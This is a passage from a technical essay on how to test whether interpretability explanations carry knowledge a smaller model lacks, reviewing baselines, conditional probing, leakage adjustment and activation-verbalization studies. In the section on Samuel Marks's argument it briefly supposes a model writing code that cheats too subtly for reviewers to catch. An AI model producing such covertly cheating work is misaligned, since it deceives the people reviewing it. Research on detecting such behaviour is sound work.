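The dense model in this comparison had the same pretraining loss as the sparse one. A dense model of equal size would have been a worse match, because making a model sparser at a fixed total size reduces its capability. The sparse model's smaller circuits might then have reflected only that it was weaker. Gao and colleagues also tuned the circuit search for each combination of model and task, with 256 runs apiece. Early results were generally poor and improved dramatically with tuning, so tuning the search only for the sparse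 model would have made the dense model's circuits look larger than necessary.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. The researchers expect better methods to reduce the compute needed but doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3.

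The circuits are unusually clear. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. The researchers used the circuit for counting nested brackets to predict that the model would fail on very long lists, and it did. But dense models that need much less compute can also do these tasks. The results show that an explanation can be detailed and accurate, but not that it contains anything a small dense model lacks.

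It is also unclear how far the circuits apply to dense models. Across individual tokens, the losses of a sparse and a dense model had a correlation of 0.93, close to the 0.94 between two dense models trained from different random seeds. But this only shows that the models have high losses on the same tokens, which might be true of any two competent models. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained a sparse model alongside maps between its activations and a dense model's. They changed a sparse feature that represented the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, which made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second attempt, on a task about colons, worked less well.

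### Fine-tuning, distillation and examples

N-gram predictors and smaller models show what is possible without special knowledge of the task. In an augmentation test, the small model could also acquire that knowledge by other means, the simplest of which is fine-tuning on practice problems with correct answers. This fine-tuning shows whether the small model already had most of the ability and lacked only practice, or failed for a trivial reason such as not knowing the answer format.

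Distillation trains the small model on the large model's outputs. These can be texts that the large model wrote or, if the tester has access to them, its probabilities for every possible next token. With probabilities, the training loss at each position is

−Σ *p*(*t*) log *q*(*t*)

where *p*(*t*) is the large model's probability for token *t*, *q*(*t*) is the small model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A text gives the small model only one token per position to learn from, whereas the probabilities also tell it how plausible the large model found all the others.

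A distilled model is often the hardest baseline to beat. An explanation that does worse than this baseline may still add knowledge beyond the smaller model, because distillation may have put the same knowledge into the small model's weights in a form people can't read. The tester can still claim that the explanation gave the small model new knowledge, but not that it was the best way to add it.

Putting a few of the large model's outputs in the small model's prompt requires no training, and in this respect is closest to giving it an explanation. Models may learn mostly local patterns from such examples. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) tested transformers on strings from artificial languages. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), a large transformer's predictions were on average 0.21 from those of a 3-gram predictor based on the strings in the prompt, and 0.36 from the true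 probabilities. If the same holds for ordinary text, examples in a prompt mainly convey format and phrasing, and an explanation that describes a method should work better than they do.

### What to hold equal

Ideally, a matched baseline differs from the tested condition only in lacking the explanation, so the tester has to equalise everything else that could affect the score.

Both conditions should use the same test questions, instructions and answer format. Neither the explainer (the person or model that writes the explanation) nor the baseline should see the test questions beforehand. An n-gram predictor should take its counts from the large model's training data if that data is public, as Nguyen's did.

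The models should also share a tokenizer, because loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.8 nats per token and its tokens average 4.4 bytes of text, while another has a loss of 2.6 and its tokens average 4.0 bytes. The first model has the lower loss per byte, at 0.64 against 0.65, despite its higher loss per token. If the tokenizers differ, the tester can report loss per byte or restrict the test to comparable items, as Michaelov and colleagues did by choosing only words that were a single token for every model.

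The baseline should have access to as many of the large model's outputs as the explainer had. If the explainer picked the best examples from a large collection, the baseline should be able to pick from the same collection. If the explainer saw probabilities as well as text, the baseline should get those too. But when the claim is that looking inside the model helps, the baseline should get the outputs without the activations, because the test is whether access to the activations helps.

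The explanation and the baseline should also get equal tuning effort. A tester who tries 20 wordings of an explanation should try 20 prompts, or 20 sets of training settings, for the baseline, and choose the best of each using questions that are not in the final test.

Finally, the baseline prompts should be as long as the prompts containing the explanation, and the small model should be allowed the same number of tokens and attempts in both conditions. If an explanation leads the small model to write 1,500 tokens of reasoning instead of 300, the extra reasoning may account for some of the improvement. Not every resource can be equalised, because distillation requires training and an explanation requires someone to write it, so the tester should report how much training and writing each comparison took.

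### An unmatched comparison

Suppose the large model solves 60% of the programming problems introduced at the start of this section. An explainer reads 10,000 of its solutions and writes a guide to its methods. The guide raises the small model's score from 30% to 42%. The table compares the guide with three baselines, using invented scores.

| Baseline | Large-model solutions available | Baseline score | *G* of the guide |
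|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | None | 30% | 40% |
| Small model with 20 solutions in its prompt | 20, chosen from the 10,000 | 39% | 14% |
| Distilled small model | 10,000 | 48% | −50% |

Compared with the first baseline alone, the guide closed 40% of the gap, but this doesn't show that explaining the solutions helped, because the explainer had seen 10,000 of them and the baseline none. A prompt of the same length, filled with well-chosen solutions, gives three-quarters of the improvement. The remaining three-point difference could easily be noise, since its standard error is about three points with 500 separate problems per condition.

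The distilled model learned more from the same 10,000 solutions than the guide conveyed. The guide might still be useful, for example because a person can read and check it. It might also consist largely of code copied from the solutions, in which case it would help the small model without explaining how the large one works.

### When ordinary training should win

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, has given a reason to expect the distilled model's win. He argues that machine learning is already very good at producing a behaviour when developers have suitable inputs and can judge the outputs, so he considers interpretability unlikely to beat the best ordinary method in such cases. He gives the example of researchers who use demonstrations of a behaviour to find a direction in a model's activations, then add or subtract it to control that behaviour. They could have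 trained the model directly on the same demonstrations.

Marks uses "interpretability" to mean methods that rely on a person understanding the model's internal computation. A probe used only as a classifier doesn't count, so it belongs among the baselines. His argument is a rule of thumb about the best method ordinary training could offer, which may be better than any that researchers have tried.

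Marks sees two kinds of case where the argument does not apply. In the first, people cannot judge the behaviour from the outputs. A model might write code that cheats too subtly for reviewers to notice, yet contain information that the code is cheating. Training on reviewers' judgements would not help much, but a method that revealed this information might.

In the second, the available data fit two accounts of the behaviour equally well. Marks and his colleagues studied a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to use gender. The researchers identified the concepts it was using and removed the irrelevant ones. It then classified professions accurately, though they had used no biographies of male nurses or female professors.

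To turn this into a comparison that distillation doesn't automatically win, a tester could distil a small model from the large model's answers on the original biographies, where gender and profession always coincide. The large model would give the same answers there whether it relied on gender or profession, so the small model may learn to rely on the wrong one. A correct explanation of which one the large model uses would predict its answers about male nurses. Marks warns, however, that even in such cases it is often simpler to get better data, and here a few of the large model's answers about male nurses would be enough.

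## Giving the explanation to the smaller model

In an augmentation test, the smaller model's existing knowledge contributes to its score both with and without the explanation, so only the difference between the two counts in the explanation's favour.

### The test step by step

1. The tester sets aside test questions before anyone writes or tunes the explanation.
2. The large and smaller models answer these questions unaided. Their scores are the 100% and 0% points of *G*.
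3. The tester gives the explanation to the smaller model, in its prompt or in its training data.
4. The smaller model answers the same questions again, under the same conditions as before.
5. The tester checks that the explanation does not contain the answers.

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any improvement comes from the text, but the model has to interpret that text without training on it. The tester can instead put the explanations in the training data. This means training two copies of the smaller model on the same questions and the same large-model answers, and adding the explanations for only one copy. Both copies then take the test without explanations. The difference between their scores shows what the explanations add to ordinary distillation.

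A general guide, which is the same for every question, can leak answers if it includes a worked example that closely resembles a test question. The tester can search for such overlaps, or write new questions after the guide is finished. An explanation of a single answer is riskier. For example, "The patient has heart disease because her blood pressure is high" gives the answer away to a reader who has learned nothing about how the large model decides. A quick check for leaks is to show a reader the explanation without the question and see whether they can still give the answer.

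### Why subtracting separate scores misleads

It might seem simpler to score the explanation by itself and subtract the smaller model's score. Suppose the large model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the smaller model 60. The tester turns the explanation into a program that answers the questions without a language model, and the program gets 55 right. Subtraction gives −5 questions, or a *G* of −17%, and the explanation looks worthless. But the program and the smaller model may succeed on different questions:

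| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model right | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Smaller model wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The program gets 20 questions right that the smaller model gets wrong. A perfect combination of the two, which is right whenever either one is, would reach 80. That closes two-thirds of the 30-point gap between the models.

Two-thirds is an upper limit, because a real system has to work out which answer to trust. On 45 questions, exactly one of the two answers is right. Choosing between them at random would get about half of these questions right, for a total of 57 or 58, which is worse than the smaller model alone. The combined system beats the smaller model only if it chooses correctly on more than 25 of the 45.

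Any second imperfect system also closes some of the gap when the combination is perfect. If each question has four options, random guesses would be right on about 10 of the 40 questions that the smaller model gets wrong, which would close a third of the gap. A second small model that gets 55% right, with errors unrelated to the first model's, would be right on 22 of the 40, slightly more than the explanation. Two small models probably share many of their errors, so the real number would be lower. To measure it, the tester should combine a second small model with the first in exactly the same way as the explanation. If the second model adds 10 correct answers and the explanation adds 20, the explanation's advantage is 10 questions, or a third of the gap.

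### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) puts the same argument in mathematical form. It concerns probes that predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from a model's activations. Researchers often compare such a probe with one given only a baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word that ignores the rest of the sentence. Most words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere, so a probe on a layer that contained only the information needed for the ambiguous words would do worse than the baseline, just as the program did worse than the smaller model.

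Their method measures usable information, which is the amount by which a source lowers the loss of the best predictor in some chosen family *V*, such as all linear classifiers. Let *Y* be the property and *R* the source. The lowest loss that a predictor in *V* can reach is

*H*(*Y* | *R*) = minimum over *f* in *V* of the average of −log *f*[*R*](*Y*)

where *f*[*R*](*Y*) is the probability that predictor *f* gives to the correct value after seeing *R*. Now let *B* be the baseline and *E* the new source. The usual comparison subtracts two separate results:

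*H*(*Y* | *B*) − *H*(*Y* | *E*)

Conditional probing lets the second predictor see both sources:

*H*(*Y* | *B*) − *H*(*Y* | *B*, *E*)

*E* now has to supply only what *B* lacks. If the predictors can ignore an input, the second quantity cannot in theory be negative, though the first can. In an augmentation test scored by loss, the top line of *G* has the second form because the tester measures the same model with and without the explanation.

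The second quantity exceeds the first by *H*(*Y* | *E*) − *H*(*Y* | *B*, *E*), the information about *Y* that the smaller model has and the explanation lacks. This difference could be very large when the explanation covers one narrow skill and the smaller model has broad knowledge.

In their main experiment, Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo, an early language model with one layer of fixed word vectors and two context-sensitive layers above it. Letting the probe use the word vectors together with an upper layer gave only slightly different results from scoring each separately. With separate scores, the second upper layer had 0.16 bits more part-of-speech information than the word vectors. When the probe could use both, the layer added 0.20 bits. The first upper layer's figure rose only from 0.20 to 0.22 bits, so the difference between the two layers halved. For named entities,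 the second layer's figure rose from 0.23 to 0.24 bits, and for sentiment it stayed at 0.13. In RoBERTa, a later model, separate scores made part-of-speech information seem to fade in the deeper layers. Conditional probing, which gives the probe both the word vectors and the layer, showed that only the part already present in the word vectors was fading.

The choice of *V* matters because a text can contain information that *V* can't use. In standard information theory, an encrypted document is as informative about its topic as the plain text, because the theory sets no limit on the computation available to decrypt it. But a linear classifier could use only the plain text. For an explanation, the reader takes the place of *V*.

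Conditional probing trains a new predictor for each comparison, so it suits explanations that differ from question to question. It does not suit a general guide, which is the same for every question, because a newly trained predictor learns nothing from an input that never changes. Such a guide can help only by changing how a smaller model with fixed weights behaves, so a tester should put it in that model's prompt.

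### The same distinction for human readers

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes an explanation's value on its own from its value to people who already have some knowledge. It starts with an ideal reasoner that draws every possible conclusion from the input. An explanation computed from the input and the model's prediction cannot improve this reasoner's decisions, because it contains nothing new. Such explanations can therefore help only readers who miss some of what the input implies.

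Guo and colleagues estimate how much of an explanation is new to people by calculating how well an ideal reasoner could do with only the decisions people made unaided, then how much better it could do if it also had the explanation. They applied this to two earlier experiments in which an AI system helped people classify text. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were not very good at it. Two kinds of explanation supplied 26% to 39% of the information missing from their decisions and raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so much of this gain may not have come from the explanations' content. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgements lacked, and none changed accuracy by more than about two points.

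### Teaching a student to imitate a teacher

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) puts the explanations into the training data. Two versions of a student model learn to imitate a teacher model from examples of the teacher's answers, and only one gets an explanation with each example. Neither version sees explanations during the test, so the explanations cannot give away the answers. The score is the share of new examples on which the student's answer matches the teacher's.

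In the main experiment, the teacher, an early language model called BERT, classified film reviews as positive or negative. The explanations highlighted the 10% of words that mattered most to the teacher's answer, according to one of seven methods. To learn from them, the student could either train its attention, which determines how much weight each word gets, to favour the highlighted words, or learn to predict the highlights as a second task.

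A BERT student trained on 1,000 examples with the attention method agreed with the teacher on 91.5% of reviews without explanations and 93.9% with highlights based on the teacher's attention. Highlights from LIME, a popular method that tests how a model responds to altered inputs, gave 91.3%. Pruthi and colleagues also tried a trivial explanation that highlighted the first tenth of the words in a positive review and the next tenth in a negative one. This would earn a perfect score in a test where the student sees the explanations, but here it lowered agreement to 82.8%.

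The protection was weaker for another student, a recurrent network without attention. With 4,000 examples, its agreement rose from 71.1% to 78.1% with the attention-based highlights, but random highlights raised it to 75.8% and the trivial ones to 77.4%. Most of this student's improvement did not depend on which words were highlighted. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations do not outperform training without explanations, which is true of most of their students but not this one.

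The benefit also shrank as the student saw more examples. In a question-answering task, explanations raised the student's score, which measures word overlap with the teacher's answers, by 7.9 points with 250 examples, by 2.9 points with 4,000, and not at all with 16,000. In another experiment, people were the teachers and highlighted the key passages in film reviews. A student trained on 600 highlighted reviews reached 81.5%, about the same as one trained on 1,200 reviews without highlights (81.1%). In these experiments, explanations reduced the number of examples the student needed, but more of the teacher's answers could replace them. An augmentation test that uses training data should therefore vary the number of examples, because a gain with few examples may disappear with more.

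The BERT student was also the same size as its teacher, so it lacked examples rather than ability. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) describes limiting a student either by using a simpler model or by training it on only part of the teacher's data. Testing whether an explanation adds knowledge beyond a smaller model calls for the simpler model.

Pruthi and colleagues also tried the method on people. Thirty crowdworkers each studied 40 reviews with the teacher's answers and highlights, then predicted its answers on 20 more without highlights. Those who had seen random highlights were right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. The differences were not statistically significant, so an explanation that helps a model learn the teacher's answers may not help a person do the same. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out how much this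 differs from the automated results, which were never meant to reproduce a study with people.

### Correcting for leaked answers

A tester who gives the reader the explanation during the test needs another way to deal with leakage. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a small language model, T5, to predict another model's answers from the question alone, the explanation alone, and both together. If T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone, they counted it as leaking. By this test, explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time for commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time for a task about whether one sentence implies another. Good explanations often mention the answer, so Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking as a fault in itself. They wanted to know what else the explanation contributed.

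For each group of items, leaking and non-leaking, they subtracted T5's accuracy with the question alone from its accuracy with both. The adjusted score is the plain average of the two differences:

adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those items, accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, and on the other ten it falls from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score is only 10, because the ten non-leaking items get the same total weight as the 90 leaking ones.

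The adjustment made a large difference on the commonsense questions. Hase and colleagues compared people's explanations with those of several models.

| Source of the explanations | T5's accuracy with question and explanation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 14.7 |
| Model that writes an explanation for every option, then chooses | 89% | 10.3 |
| Model that explains its answer afterwards | 92% | −1.3 |
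| Model that explains without seeing its answer | 81% | −7.1 |

The explanations that would have ranked first on accuracy alone had an adjusted score close to zero.

To check T5's judgements, three of the researchers did the same task on 600 items. Their judgements of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's. For whether each explanation helped, the correlation was 0.29, so the score is a rough guide to what people would find useful. Crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality were most closely related to leakage and hardly related to the adjusted score.

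Pruthi and colleagues doubt that averaging two groups solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, one group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak trivially, the score can still be high, because the leaking group gets full credit for every item T5 could not have predicted from the question. Equal weighting also makes the score noisy. When 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score. Withholding explanations at test time avoids these problems, but it requires training the smaller model.

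### New information in a written rationale

Some explanations merely restate the question and answer. Asked where to keep mushrooms fresh, a model might answer "refrigerator" and explain that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, call this a vacuous rationale and use it as a baseline. They fine-tuned two evaluators, one to predict the answer from the vacuous rationale *b* and the other to predict it from *b* together with the real rationale *r*. The score for answer *y* is

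REV = log *g*[*r*, *b*](*y*) − log *g*′[*b*](*y*)

where *g* and *g*′ give the two evaluators' probabilities. This is conditional probing with *b* as the baseline. A positive score means that the rationale adds information in support of the answer, zero means that it adds nothing, and a negative score means that it points elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues used REV to score human-written rationales for four datasets. The average was 1.39 for questions about how one quantity affects another, 0.79 for one set of commonsense questions and 0.24 for another set with known quality problems. It was only 0.08 for the sentence-implication task, because most of those rationales follow a template such as "A implies B". The leakage-adjusted score, however, was high for vacuous rationales on the dataset where Chen and colleagues compared the two measures. REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same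 order as human judges did on a sample of 230 questions.

A high-scoring rationale can still be wrong. When GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google model, reasoned before answering commonsense questions, GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA had the higher average score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. LaMDA's reasoning supported its wrong answers as well as its right ones. The score also depends on the evaluators. The vacuous rationale already contains the answer, so if an evaluator reliably picked it out, the real rationale could add nothing.

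REV measures what a rationale adds to its question and answer, which is a weaker requirement than adding knowledge that a smaller model lacks. For example, "Refrigerators slow the growth of mould" would score well, but most small models could have generated it.

### A test with a smaller language model

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested the same explanations in two ways. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both questions and explained their answers to the first. In one test, GPT-5-mini predicted the original model's answer to the second question with and without the explanation. In the other, a student model with 3 billion parameters learned to produce either the original model's answers alone or its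 answers and explanations, and then answered new questions unaided. The table shows how much the explanations changed the percentage of answers that exactly matched the original model's.

| Explanation | GPT-5-mini | 3-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | +9.9 to +16.9 | −1.0 to +0.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer (Llama 3) | +24.0 | +15.3 |
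| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer (Mistral) | +18.4 | +3.3 |

The quoted sentences helped GPT-5-mini a great deal but did not help the student, probably because GPT-5-mini's prompt, as Hong and Roth print it, contains both questions but not the passage. A quoted sentence may have given GPT-5-mini text in which it could find the second answer. The student always had the passage, so the sentence added no information. This leakage differs from the kind Hase and colleagues corrected for, because the explanation reveals part of the input rather than the answer. The tester can prevent it by giving the reader the full input in both conditions.

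The average gain also hides losses. For Llama 3, the quoted sentence corrected 265 of GPT-5-mini's predictions but made 61 correct ones wrong, a net improvement of 204. Recording the result for each question shows whether an explanation helps on the questions that matter here, those the large model gets right and the smaller one gets wrong.

Step-by-step reasoning helped both readers, but much of the information in it was not specific to the model that wrote it. GPT-5-mini's score at predicting Llama 3's answers rose by 24.0 points with Llama's own reasoning, 22.8 with Qwen's and 19.0 with Mistral's. Knowledge of the passage helps a smaller model answer questions about it, so it supports the claim that the explanation improves ability, but it is weak evidence that the explanation describes how Llama works. A tester can separate these two claims by giving the reader another model's explanation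 of the same items, as Hong and Roth did.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The AlphaZero study used a weaker learner to filter concepts before teaching them to people. Its concepts are directions in AlphaZero's activations. As *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* describes, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered from the same position. They then searched for the sparsest vector *v* that satisfied

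*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each move, where *z*⁺ is the network's activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ its activations along a worse one. A vector that meets these conditions may represent something that AlphaZero was trying to achieve. The researchers next looked for other positions in which the best plan satisfied the same conditions. In one of them, most players would use a rook to attack the exposed black king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board.

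Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, then tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of the moves in that concept's positions. The researchers trained it on AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained it on random positions. They kept a concept only if the student learned more from the concept's positions than from random ones, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A further filter removed concepts that human games already contained.

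Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) report that all four improved, but call the study small and preliminary. An unsigned commentary, *How well does an AI student's learnability predict a human's*, puts the average improvement at 0.85 puzzles. It also argues that the study cannot show that the filter predicts what people can learn, because the grandmasters never saw concepts the filter had rejected. The grandmasters may also have improved partly because they had learned to look for counterintuitive moves.

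This is still a strong design for testing added knowledge. The student demonstrably lacked the skill, the test positions were new, and the control ruled out extra practice in general as the cause of the improvement. But the teaching material was only positions and moves, with no verbal account, and the researchers say the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. The study shows that knowledge can pass from a stronger system to a weaker one through well-chosen examples, but not that anyone could write the knowledge down.

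### When the smaller model does not improve

A smaller model may fail to improve even when the explanation contains something new, for example because of how it received the explanation. In the experiment where people highlighted 600 film reviews, Pruthi and colleagues' student improved by six points when it trained its attention on the highlights, but its score fell slightly when it learned to predict them as a second task. The highlights, reviews and student were the same in both cases. A tester who had tried only the second method might have concluded that the highlights were useless.

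The smaller model may also be unable to use information that the explanation contains. Guo and colleagues showed Qwen3-14B, a language model, a classifier's most important sparse-autoencoder features for each input and had it judge whether the classifier's training data had included toxic comments. They estimated that three features were enough for an ideal reader to do nearly as well as possible, but Qwen's accuracy rose by only two points with three features and four points with five. Similarly, some of the concepts rejected in the AlphaZero study may be real but build on other concepts that the student had not learned.

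A test with a small sample can also miss a real improvement. With 100 separate questions in each condition and a 30-point gap between the models, the explanation could close about 45% of the gap without the test detecting it.

A positive control helps distinguish these cases. The tester gives the smaller model an explanation that definitely contains the missing knowledge, such as an expert's correct account of the method, in the same format and at about the same length. If the model improves with the expert's account but not with the explanation under test, the explanation is probably at fault. If it improves with neither, the test cannot detect added knowledge in that model, and the tester should try another way of giving the explanation or a more capable model.

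If an explanation doesn't help the smaller model, the reason matters for any claim that the explanation lacks the large model's knowledge, though it may not matter much to someone who just wants to improve that particular smaller model. If a medium-sized model improves with the same explanation, the explanation probably contains something the smaller model could not use, unless the medium-sized model filled in the missing parts from its own knowledge.

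## Checking whether the reader supplied the knowledge

A capable reader can give the right answer even when the explanation contributes nothing. Suppose a second model receives a large model's activations for the word "yen" and reports that they represent the currency of Japan. It may have found that fact in the activations, or it may have found only the word "yen" and added the rest from its own knowledge. In the second case, its report isn't evidence that the large model knows the fact. If the second model can also see the original text, it can give the same answer without using the activations.

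To check whether the reader supplied the knowledge, the tester runs the same reader on the same items without the explanation. This reader-only baseline keeps the input text, the question, the instructions, any examples and the number of attempts the same. If the reader answers 78% of the items correctly without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has added only 2 of the 22 percentage points the reader was missing, or about 9%.

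In an augmentation test, the smaller model's unaided score is already this baseline. But tests of interpretability tools often use a reader at least as capable as the model under study, such as the simulator in Paulo and Belrose's rewriting experiment. A strong reader makes the baseline hard to beat, so an explanation that improves its score must contain something hard to infer from the input. An explanation that doesn't improve the score might still help a weaker reader.

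### Methods that put activations into words

Several methods use one language model, the reader, to translate another's activations into ordinary language. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two of them. Patchscopes inserts a single token's activation into the reader while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", which the reader then completes. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the reader to answer questions about the activations of all input tokens at one layer. In both methods, the reader receives the activations but not the input text.

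The researchers used questions from earlier evaluations of these methods. Each question concerned a fact about something in the input, such as a country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B was both the model under study and the reader. For the reader-only baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, with no activations.

They also measured how much of the text the activations preserve. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstruction to the ordinary copy in place of the original text. The table shows the share of correct answers.

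| Fact | Patchscopes | LIT | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

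On average, LIT did no better than a reader that saw only the text. It did better on the two questions about athletes and worse on food. Patchscopes did much worse, even though it tried the activation in every layer of the reader and got credit if any of the outputs contained the answer. With another model, Ministral 8B, the text-only reader scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The scoring slightly disadvantaged the text-only reader, because it looked for the answer in the first 20 tokens and an ordinary chatbot can be wordy.

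The reconstructed text was as useful as the original. LIT could therefore get its whole score by recovering the input's words from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. The experiment doesn't prove that LIT works this way, but it shows that we can't use these questions to determine whether it does. Reconstruction from a single token's activation was less successful, matching Patchscopes on about half of the categories.

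### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Millicent Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the target (the model under study) on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The texts gave each person's country, favourite food, favourite sport and three other attributes. The reader had not been trained on any information about these people.

In one version of the data, people's attributes fitted their names, so a reader could often guess a person's country from the name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a reader given only the question. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, these figures fell to 3% and 2%, and the readers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In another version, both the names and the attributes were made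 up, and both methods scored zero on every attribute, although the researchers had confirmed that the target knew the facts.

A score of zero might only mean that the reader could not produce words it had never seen. The researchers therefore trained the reader on the invented facts as well. They also tested the case where only the reader knew the facts. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes.

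| Target knows the facts | Reader knows the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Readers that had the facts did about as well when the target had no information about these people as when it had learned about them. Some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values in the versions with a trained reader, and Patchscopes had many attempts. The rest of the correct answers in the last row must have come from the reader.

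The failures in the first row are harder to interpret. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only about 0.25, so the activations may not have contained the facts in an easily readable form. The experiments also used fairly small models, and larger readers might behave differently. Still, the experiments show that a fluent and correct description of a model's activations can come from the reader's own knowledge.

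### Models that explain themselves

If the reader does best when it shares the target's knowledge, the obvious choice of reader is a copy of the target. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models have privileged access to themselves, meaning that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them.

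Their main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B as the target. Each explainer learned to describe the kinds of text that activate a sparse-autoencoder feature, given the feature's direction. The researchers then tested the explainers on new features and on whole activations. The score was the same kind of correlation that Bills and colleagues used for neurons, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
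|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, unaligned | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 33.7 | 38.9 |

A copy of the target did better than an unaligned model with nine times as many parameters. But Llama 3 8B, a slightly older relative, did about as well as the copy, and the larger model improved greatly after a trained map aligned its activations with the target's. The advantage therefore came from having similar activations, which a different model can also have. This similarity also reduced the training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 71% of its final score on another measure of description quality, while Qwen reached 35% of its own lower final score.

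Belinda Li and colleagues also had explainers predict what a target would output if some of its activations came from a different input. For example, the target might be completing "Paris is the capital of" with an activation from a sentence about Rome. When Qwen3 8B was the target, Qwen predicted the exact outcome 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. When Llama was the target, Llama predicted the exact outcome 48.6% of the time and Qwen 41.7%.

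This experiment includes something close to a reader-only baseline. The researchers retrained each matching explainer without showing it the inserted activation, and its accuracy fell by only about four points, to 59.9% for Qwen and 45.2% for Llama. Even without the activation, each model predicted its own outcomes better than the other model did with it. A copy of the target shares much of the knowledge behind the target's answers about Paris or Rome, so most of the advantage here may come from that knowledge rather than from reading the activation.

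Matching the explainer to the model it explained mattered less in another task, where the explainer predicted whether a model's multiple-choice answer would change if a hint were removed from the question. Each explainer predicted its own outcomes more accurately than the other model's. But Qwen was the better explainer for Llama on this task, predicting Llama's outcomes correctly 33.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for Llama itself.

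### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Facts about currencies and capitals are easy to look up. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether interpretability tools help a reader predict behaviour whose cause is less obvious. Its pipeline, CHIVE, collects a model's responses to prompts from real conversations, looks for unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script and gave the wrong range for a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

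From such experiments, the researchers built 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each claim states that a particular edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only clear cases, with a measured change of at least 50 points for true claims and at most 15 for false ones. A reader, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

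- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the strongest features at a token, with their labels.

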